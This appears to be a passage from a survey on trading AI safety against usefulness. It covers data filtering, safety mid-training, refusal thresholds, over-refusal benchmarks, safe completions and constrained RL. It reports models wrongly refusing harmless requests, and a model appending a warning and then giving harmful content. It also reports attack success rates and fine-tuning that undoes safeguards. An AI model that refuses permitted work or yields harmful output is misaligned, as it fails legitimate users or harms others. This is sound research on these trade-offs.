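If 2% of the sentences in a model's training data are offensive, a model that imitates the data perfectly will produce offensive sentences 2% of the time. Conditional training labels the sentences as good or bad so that the model learns to imitate each kind separately, and the developer then uses the label to select the good kind. The model can still learn facts and vocabulary from the bad sentences, which it could not do if the developer had deleted them.

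Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods, including *filtering*, which discards the documents with the worst average scores. They measured how much unwanted content the models wrote, and used the KL divergence from GPT-3 as a rough measure of lost capability. Conditional training was on the Pareto frontier for all three kinds of text. It lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering also reduced unwanted content well, but on personal information and code style it lost more capability than any other method.

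Judging models by their closeness to GPT-3 favours ordinary pretraining, which is how GPT-3 was trained, so direct tests of ability are more informative. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage and came close to it on a set of language-understanding tasks. It did worse than ordinary pretraining on programming problems, while filtering matched ordinary pretraining when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. So how much each method hurt performance depended on the task, even in these small models.

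To test whether timing matters, the researchers took ordinary models that were halfway or nine-tenths of the way through pretraining and used the scores only for the rest of training. On personal information, the average score for unwanted content was 0.0013 with conditional training from the start, 0.0018 when the feedback began halfway, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The models that started earlier did better, but they also saw more labelled text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of when the feedback came from the effect of how much there was.

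### Removing dangerous knowledge

Conditional training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, where someone may find a way to extract it. That matters little for rude language but a lot for information about weapons. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

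In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. To filter the data, a program first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A small classifier, trained on labelled scientific papers, could then return the harmless documents to the training data.

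Filtering with the list alone removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final stage. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to training computation. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, which meant repeating a little of the remaining text.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but less hazardous biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they showed the model each option separately and counted the one it gave the highest probability as its answer. Guessing gives 25% in both versions. The last column averages four general tests, including MMLU.

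| Filter, main stage | Filter, final stage | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

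The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. Their average scores on the general tests ranged from half a point below the unfiltered model's to almost two points above it. The increase is probably not a real benefit of filtering. Nearly all of it comes from LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on it and the model in the third row about 54%, but another set of results in the same paper gives the unfiltered model 51.9%, so that score is evidently not very stable. The two models' averages on the other three tests differ by about 0.1 points.

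Missing knowledge also proved much harder to restore than refusals are to remove. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous subjects.

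Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a small language model to score documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They drew on a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

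Anthropic's filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The best filter in O'Brien and colleagues' table removed half of the advantage when the model could see the answer options, though the two groups used different models and selections of questions. Anthropic's filter caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science at the chosen threshold. The mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

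Even without filtering, the models in both experiments had fairly little knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size to O'Brien and colleagues' model but was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the WMDP questions, compared with about 43% for their unfiltered model. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

Few research groups can afford pretraining experiments like those of O'Brien and colleagues, which used a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies with enough money for such work say very little about their pretraining. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for its open-weights model, but O'Brien and colleagues found no company that had published exactly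 how it filtered its data.

### Losses by design and losses elsewhere

A lower score on WMDP is a gain in safety but also a loss of performance. One of the test's topics is the use of viruses to carry genes into cells, which a gene therapy researcher would want a model to understand. Removing a model's knowledge of a subject necessarily makes it worse at answering questions about that subject from memory, whatever the dataset or algorithm.

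Filtering the pretraining data seems to do very little harm to a model's performance on unrelated subjects. Neighbouring subjects are at more risk. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged performance on harmless chemistry and biology. A developer can adjust the filter's threshold to trade safety against this harmless knowledge.

How much harmless knowledge a developer has to give up depends on how well the filter distinguishes dangerous text from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms included "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in plenty of harmless medical writing. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A better classifier would wrongly remove less text. But some documents contain facts with both harmless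 and harmful uses, and no classifier can keep a fact for one use and remove it for the other.

It is also hard to tell in advance which classifier will filter best. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate, a large model given written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. But when they used it to double-check the small model's choices on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly *more* knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

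Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions along with passages containing the answers, and the models did well. This is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download, since users can supply the missing text themselves. A company that runs the model on its own computers could use this to its advantage by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts. The deliberate loss of capability would then mainly affect users the company had not vetted.

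### Unwanted behaviour is harder to filter out

Filtering training data works against requests for help with biological weapons, but it does much less to stop a model from insulting people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because helping with a weapon takes precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. Insulting someone takes almost no specialist knowledge, and a tendency to be rude or to comply with any request can develop from many kinds of text. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. The filtered models were only slightly harder to make harmful through fine-tuning, and they were more vulnerable to one type of harmful prompt.

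Filtering toxic text can also remove useful knowledge. For example, a model that helps moderate a forum has to recognise abuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing about 9% of a large text collection for toxicity lowered measures of how much toxic text a model generates by 18% on average. As one would expect, it also lowered the model's scores for identifying toxic text, though only by 1%.

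Keeping some toxic text in the pretraining data may even improve safety. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first but were easier to detoxify afterwards. They recognised toxicity better, and their internal representation of it was less entangled with other features, so a detoxification method can act on it with less effect on those features. Beyond some point, adding toxic text seemed to make the models harder to steer. A developer who compared models straight after pretraining would prefer the one trained on the smallest amount of toxic text, even though another might be less toxic after later training.

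### Rewriting harmful text

Another option is to keep the information in a harmful document but change how it is presented. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite much of the unsafe material with explanations and context. One rewrite turns a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and the racism behind it. They used the worst material to create conversations in which an assistant declines a request, and short educational texts about why certain behaviour is wrong.

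The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this data. They then gave all the models the same kind of instruction training, which included refusals, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds something to the one above.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
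|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Labels on unsafe passages added | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possibility is that the safest text was less varied. Either way, the result agrees with the other evidence that filtering alone is a poor way to change behaviour.

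The labels in the last row resemble those in conditional training. A special marker appears at random points in unsafe passages, where it makes up 5% of the text, and never appears in safe ones. When the team introduced the marker only during instruction training, about 30% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning on GSM8K. This compares early and late safety training more directly than the rest of the table does, although here too the model trained with the marker earlier was trained on far more of it.

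Before the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks rarely succeeded on any of the models, so a developer who tested them then would have found little benefit from the safer pretraining. On nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models trained on rewritten data performed about as well as those trained on raw web text. The paper is inconsistent about whether rewriting the data made models refuse more harmless requests. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports none.

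Adding new text does not always help. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false documents about dangerous biology into their models' final training stage, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the models often did better on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The false documents may have made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing.

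### Safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have tried adding safety data between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning, in a stage called *mid-training*. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from pretrained Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They collected 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, including mathematics problems. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote a structured document covering the goal, relevant knowledge and possible consequences of answering, then a chain of reasoning leading to an answer. A larger model checked these outputs, and the original model trained on those that passed, about 200 million tokens in total.

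Before any further training, attacks on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 6.6% of the time, down from 34.1%. Its average score on seven capability tests rose from 47.6% to 73.1%, but this overstates how much the model learned, because a raw pretrained model has had little training in answering questions in the required form. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose much less, from 70.3% to 77.1%.

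Comparing models after SFT is fairer, because by then all of them have learned to answer. For SFT, Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 examples, either an equal mix of safety and general tasks or general tasks alone. They also took data from *Safety Pretraining* and from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents meant to improve alignment and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

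| Training before SFT | Attacks, mixed SFT | Capability, mixed SFT | Attacks, general SFT | Capability, general SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 65.6% | 13.6% | 59.4% |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 7.7% | 73.8% | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| *Alignment Pretraining* data | 7.3% | 73.7% | 14.5% | 73.3% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 74.9% | 7.6% | 74.9% |

The mid-trained model was safer and more capable than the others, and it lost little safety when SFT contained no safety examples. The models given the other two kinds of early safety data were less safe after general SFT than the model with no such data. However, Zhao and colleagues trained finished Qwen models on samples of these datasets instead of pretraining new ones, so the experiment does not fully test either method.

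The safety data may not be the only reason for the large gap in capability between the first row and the rest. The model in the first row learned from solutions it had written itself, while the two models below it learned from solutions written by a mid-trained model, so better SFT data could explain much of their advantage. Mid-training also included extra practice on ordinary tasks, which could raise capability with or without the safety data.

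Zhao and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the training stage by using the same self-written reasoning for both SFT and mid-training. SFT left the 4-billion-parameter model with 22.8% successful attacks and 68.9% capability, while mid-training gave 7.5% and 74.7%. They attribute the difference to the stage, but in both cases the reasoning was the first thing the model trained on after pretraining, so the difference must come from *how* they trained it. For example, their mid-training teaches the model to predict every token, including those in the prompt, whereas SFT usually covers only the answer. The 22.8% is also surprisingly high, since the model in the first row of the table reached 10.8% after SFT on a much smaller set of its own solutions.

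The results with reinforcement learning are easier to interpret, because both models at each size trained on the same 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, GRPO. When the prompts included safety tasks, the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model ended up scoring 5.9 points higher than the ordinary one on safety and 4.0 points higher on capability. Replacing the safety prompts with general ones, so that nothing rewarded safety, lowered the ordinary model's final safety score by 13.2 points and the mid-trained model's by only 1.4.

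The share of harmful prompts in mid-training made a large difference. With the total amount of data fixed, a mixture with no harmful prompts left the model vulnerable to attacks. When every prompt was harmful, no attack succeeded, but the model refused far more harmless requests and became less capable. A mixture with 25% harmful prompts gave the best overall balance. A developer who tried only the two extremes would see a steep trade-off between safety and capability, but a better mixture avoids most of it.

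## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Several of the training methods described so far made language models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Refusing a chemistry student's harmless question is a loss to the student, as a wrong answer would be, but tests of mathematics and programming do not measure such refusals. In this section, safety means how often a model refuses a harmful request or answers it safely, and performance means how useful the model is to people making harmless requests.

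### Moving the threshold

We can think of a model as estimating how harmful a request is and refusing if the estimate is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that look suspicious.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. The figures are invented.

| Model and threshold | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,900 | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
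|---|---|---|---|
| First model, high threshold | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| First model, low threshold | 95 | 1,980 | 95% |
| Second model | 95 | 495 | 84% |

Lowering the first model's threshold makes it refuse 15 more harmful requests and 1,485 more harmless ones, or 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. The second model distinguishes the two kinds better, so it refuses as many harmful requests as the first model does at its strict setting, and no more harmless ones than the first model does at its lenient setting. Most of the second model's refusals are still mistakes, because harmless requests are so much more common.

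### One curve for each model

Most language models have no explicit refusal threshold that developers can adjust. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) built one into Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the model to begin every reply with either a refusal marker or an answer marker. Before the reply starts, software inserts the refusal marker if its probability is above a chosen threshold. They tested the model on CoCoNot, which has 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer.

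In August 2026, Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, used these results to test a simple formula. If $R$ is the share of harmless requests that a model answers and $S$ is the share of harmful requests that it refuses, then

$$\text{logit}(R) + \text{logit}(S) = K, \qquad \text{logit}(u) = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The formula for $K$ comes from writing the logit of answering as $q - a$ for a harmless request and $-q - a$ for a harmful one, where $a$ is the model's general tendency to refuse and $q$ measures how differently it treats the two kinds. Then $\text{logit}(R) = q - a$. Refusing is the opposite of answering, so its logit has the opposite sign, and $\text{logit}(S) = q + a$. Adding the two cancels $a$ and leaves $2q$, which is $K$. Moving the threshold changes only $a$, which leaves $K$ unchanged and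 moves the model along a single curve. Reaching a better curve requires a larger $K$. In the invented example, $K$ is 4.33 for the first model at both thresholds and 5.89 for the second.

Any single pair of $R$ and $S$ gives some value of $K$, so the formula can be tested only by checking whether $K$ stays constant as the threshold moves. Du and colleagues read twelve points for each of two models off a chart in *Refusal Tokens*. For one model, the formula fit well, with $K$ staying between 3.21 and 3.77 while the share of correct refusals ranged from 71% to 98%. For the other, $K$ ranged from 3.31 to 4.93 and was lowest towards the two ends of the curve, so a single value describes that model only roughly.

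In this experiment, $K$ measures something broader than the ability to recognise danger, although Du and colleagues call it the "hazard discrimination capability". Only one of CoCoNot's five kinds of request is about safety. The others include questions that leave out necessary information and requests for the model's own opinions.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Both models were trained on roughly 10,000 refusals, but the second was also trained on about 1,000 examples of *contrast data*, which are requests that resemble the ones to refuse but should be answered. Its average $K$ was 4.47, compared with 3.47 for the first. When both models wrongly refused 8.1% of the harmless requests, the first refused 72.2% of the requests it should refuse, and the second refused 92.2%. The advantage disappeared at the strictest setting, where both models refused over 60% of the harmless requests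 and about 98% of the requests they should refuse.

Jain and colleagues also report results without adjusting the threshold. The second column below covers only CoCoNot's safety requests, and the last column averages several general tests, including MMLU.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 55.2% | 1.3% | 61.9% |
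| Refusals added | 99.5% | 32.9% | 61.0% |
| Refusals and contrast data added | 99.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% |

Contrast data removed more than half of the mistaken refusals without letting any more harmful requests through, so this part of the trade-off depended on the data. The rate of mistaken refusals still did not fall back to 1.3%. The harmless lookalikes are deliberately difficult, though, and a model would refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests.

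In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to refuse only questions about events too recent for the models to know. Training on about 2,000 such refusals also raised the refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions from about 0% to 15%. The rate did not rise when the training data also included an equal number of answerable questions about dated events. DirectRefusal trained reasoning models only on refusals, with no answerable questions to balance them.

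Developers can also set separate thresholds for different kinds of refusal. Jain and colleagues used a separate marker for each of CoCoNot's five kinds to make a model stricter about two of them. Refusals of those two kinds rose by about 5 and 8 percentage points, while mistaken refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

### Measuring over-refusal

The usual test of over-refusal is XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024). It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026). *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a process", a routine computer task.

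A model that answers every prompt has an over-refusal rate of zero, so its refusal rate on unsafe prompts matters too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on stock refusals refused 9.2% of the safe prompts but only 76.0% of the unsafe ones. The researchers had another language model classify each reply as a refusal or not, because a polite refusal may contain none of the phrases that a keyword search looks for.

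Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest to more types of prompt and to long conversations, where mistaken refusals were especially common. In single exchanges, DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of safe prompts and 81.3% of unsafe ones, while Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% and 83.8%. The researchers also tried finding the words that triggered a refusal and telling the model to ignore them. Models then answered many more safe prompts, but the method could also weaken their refusals of unsafe ones.

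Developers can train on a fixed list of prompts, deliberately or accidentally, so *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new ones. It draws harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents and harmless ones from Wikipedia. The table shows some of its results, with $K$ calculated from the two percentages.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused or answered safely | Harmless prompts answered | $K$ |
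|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 6.0 |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.9% | 97.7% | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 99.6% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% | not defined |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 seem about equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, though GPT-5 seems a little stricter. Phi-4 did worse than either on both measures, so a developer could improve it on one measure without worsening the other. Two models scored above 92% on both, so Deniz and colleagues go too far in concluding that current training objectives cannot separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. However, $K$ is unreliable when scores are near 100%. If Grok 4 had answered 98.6% of the harmless prompts instead of 99.6%, its $K$ would be 5.0.

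A model's safety score can be interpreted differently once we know how often the model refuses harmless prompts. Deniz and colleagues report that safety fell with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 93.8% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 85.5% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model often added an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. But it refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.7% for the smaller model, so it may have been more lenient rather than worse at recognising harm.

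### Judging the answer instead of the request

Besides answering fully or refusing, a model can give part of an answer, an option not covered so far. This is useful for *dual-use* requests, whose answers serve both harmless and harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this.

OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning model o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. In an example from the researchers, two prompts ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework composition. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. Its decision depended on the wording, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

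Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. One model scores how safe each reply is, $s$, and another how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In an invented example, complete instructions for a dual-use request score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1.0. The reward is the product of the two scores, so each response earns 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 and 1.0 earns 0.6, so training makes it more likely. Somebody still has to decide how much detail lowers the safety score $s$, so the threshold has not gone away entirely. Multiplying the scores also lets helpfulness make up for a small lapse in safety. A reply that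 scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would earn 0.7, more than the general explanation.

The written policy changed too, and refusals now depend on whether a reply would make it materially easier to do harm. The model may therefore describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not give instructions. Clear intent to do harm still matters, so if a user says that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that it would give to others.

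To compare types of safety training, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models that differed only in that respect. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects too. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and a language model rated the replies.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and, among the safe replies, slightly more helpful. Overall safety on harmless and openly malicious prompts stayed about the same, although it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. Its unsafe replies were also usually less harmful. Of those about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared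 with 42.7% of o3's.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also judged pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Comparison | Safe replies, refusal training | Safe replies, safe completions | Judged more helpful, refusal training | Judged more helpful, safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

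The controlled comparison matters most because the amount of safety training was the same. Changing the objective was enough to improve both measures, so some of the loss under refusal training was avoidable.

The gain in helpfulness is harder to interpret. It was largest on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, but a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 3. A large gain was therefore almost guaranteed, and it does little for people with legitimate questions. The average also leaves out detailed answers that a legitimate user might have valued most, because the language model rated helpfulness only for safe replies. In the firework example, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered general guidance on standards and equipment, so a professional planning a display would have got more from o3. OpenAI was also testing its own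 method.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It has the model refuse the same requests as before and changes only the refusals, making them more explanatory and constructive.

### When two users send the same words

Contrast data and safe completions help a model respond to differences between requests, or between possible answers. Neither can help if a harmful user and a harmless one send exactly the same words and want the same information. The model must then refuse both with the same probability $p$. This gives $S = p$ and $R = 1 - p$, so the two logits cancel and $K$ is zero, whatever the training data.

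Suppose 60 of the 10,000 users ask an identical question, and 50 of them mean no harm. The model fails those 50 if it refuses, but if it answers, it also helps the 10 who intend harm. Refusing at random half the time fails 25 harmless users and helps 5 harmful ones, on average. Better data could make the model perfect on the other 9,940 requests without changing this tradeoff. A partial answer can reduce the conflict, but it doesn't fully help the 50 if they need the missing detail. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data denies the answer to all 60.

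Sometimes the harmless user and the harmful one need different things, so an answer can help the harmless one more. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for advice that would help someone only if a coworker really was being unkind to them. The model replied that no answer could work only for sincere people. It then suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a manager, which is more useful to someone being mistreated than to someone trying to hurt a coworker.

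Their October 2026 results include a game in which no such answer exists. A treasure is in one of two places with equal probability, and a defender and an attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. With no advice, both average 1/2. If an AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages 3/4, because the attacker guesses wrong half the time. If both hear the advice, both go to the right place and she averages 1/2 again, and no other wording of the advice would raise her average.

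Under the theorem introduced earlier, advice available to both players cannot always fully help the defender while sometimes leaving the attacker without enough help. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. It also assumes that both players have everything they need to interpret the advice, which rules out a message in a code that only the defender can decipher.

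The theorem also matters in practice only if the attacker could not have found his best strategy alone. In that case, any two of the three conditions can hold together, since the AI can advise the defender privately, advise everybody, or say nothing. The proof does not show how much harm an AI could prevent by being slightly less helpful, so a small reduction in helpfulness might remove most of the conflict.

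Saying nothing is not always safe, either. In another of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. An AI designed to help her will announce that she is strong when she is, because this deters an attack. The attacker can therefore infer from silence that she is weak, and he attacks in force. Her average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. She would do better if the AI had committed in advance to staying silent in both cases.

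### Finding out who is asking

The main reply to these results is that a provider can know more about a request than its words. Identity checks add information, and so does *tiered access*, in which approved users get a less restricted system than the public. Suppose a check confirms 40 of the 50 harmless users in the example and none of the 10 harmful ones. The model can answer those 40 in full and refuse the other 20, so it fails only 10 harmless users and helps nobody do harm. It could not achieve both from the words alone. The conflict remains just as strong among the 20 unconfirmed users, because the model still can't tell which of them are harmless.

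Mattsson and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already given some frontier models only to approved parties, at least at first. Among the 2026 releases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Comparing a pair like Fable and Mythos would give an unusually clean measure of how safeguards affect the handling of harmless requests, because the underlying model is the same and any difference would come from the safeguards alone.

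A check on users is more useful the harder it is to pass dishonestly. An attacker can invent a history or behave well through several conversations, and will do so if the advice is worth the effort. Stricter checks make this harder, but they require people to give up more privacy. The harmless users who are still refused are then those who cannot prove who they are, such as a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

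## Task success and harm in agents that act

An agent can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. A delivery robot may run into someone, and a travel-booking program may type a password into a fake website. Checking who made the request would not prevent either harm. In this section, performance means how much of its task an agent completes, and safety means how little harm it does in the process.

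### Putting a price on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores for an agent. Each action earns some reward and may also incur a cost, which stands for harm. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, $J_c$ is its expected total cost and $d$ is the limit.

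A common approach turns the limit into a price. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid tasks for reinforcement learning, writes the combined objective, for a single limit, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is the reward that training subtracts for each unit of cost. Training improves the policy using the current $\lambda$, and raises $\lambda$ when the cost is over the limit or lowers it (never below zero) when the cost is under the limit.

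Suppose a delivery robot has a slow route with reward 10 and cost 5, and a fast route with reward 20 and cost 45, and its average cost must not exceed 25. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of cost, the fast route is worth $20 - 4.5 = 15.5$ and the slow one 9.5, so the robot always takes the fast route and exceeds the limit, and the penalty rises. At a penalty of 0.5, the slow route is worth 7.5 and the fast one -2.5, so the robot always takes the slow route and the penalty falls. At 0.25, both routes are worth 8.75. The best permitted policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 15 and an average cost of 25.

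A developer could instead set a fixed penalty by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models inside a learned simulator, rejects this approach because the result is sensitive to the penalty chosen and nothing enforces a boundary. In the example, the robot is always fast if the fixed penalty is below 0.25 and always slow if it is above.

The limit applies only to the average cost, so the robot that alternates between routes satisfies it even though half of its deliveries have a cost of 45. Limiting the average is the wrong approach if a single bad delivery could kill someone.

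### When the limit binds, and when training loses more than it must

A limit of 50 would not reduce the robot's reward, because the fast route already complies. A limit of 25 reduces the best reward from 20 to 15. Fan and colleagues prove that whenever a limit reduces the best achievable reward, every best policy within it does as much harm as the limit allows. If one did less, mixing in a small enough share of an unrestricted best policy would raise the reward and keep the harm within the limit, so the original policy could not have been the best.

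Real training often stops short of that point. If the robot settles on taking the fast route a quarter of the time, its average cost is 15 and its average reward is 12.5, which is 7.5 less than the unrestricted robot's reward. The limit required a loss of only 5, so the other 2.5 is due to the algorithm.

One reason is that the gradients for reward and cost can conflict near the limit, so training swings between increasing reward and correcting violations. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to reduce these swings by removing the conflicting part of a gradient, much as SAVeR² did for language models. Fan and colleagues remove the part of the reward gradient that would change the cost, then add a separate push towards the limit. This push lowers the cost of a policy over the limit and raises the cost of one under it. It deliberately makes a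 safe policy less safe because the method treats $d$ as the amount of harm the developer accepts. I would be wary of doing this where the cost estimate is poor, since a policy at the limit has no margin for error.

The theorem covers all possible policies in a world with finitely many states and actions. A neural network may be unable to represent the best policy, and Fan and colleagues claim only local guarantees for their training method.

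### Simulated robots

Safety-Gymnasium is a standard set of tests for such methods. In its navigation tasks, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes them, a robot earns reward for moving towards a goal and receives penalties for touching hazards, pushing them out of place or leaving a safe region. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses tasks of this kind and sets a limit of 25 on the total penalty per run. Fan and colleagues report that on one navigation task their method earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and kept closer to the limit.

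Older results show roughly how much reward a poor algorithm can lose. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained simulated robots under several limits at once, which gives the gradients more ways to conflict. The table shows two tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. CRPO updates the policy to improve reward when it is within its limits and to reduce cost when it is not.

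| Method | PG-v2, reward | PG-v2, cost | CG-v2, reward | CG-v2, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers alone | 1.5 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| Multipliers with gradient shaping | 16.7 | 0.84 | 30.6 | 1.11 |
| CRPO | 18.3 | 1.75 | 31.4 | 1.03 |

(The paper gives the average reward for multipliers alone as 1.72, which is the sum of the two rewards rather than their mean.)

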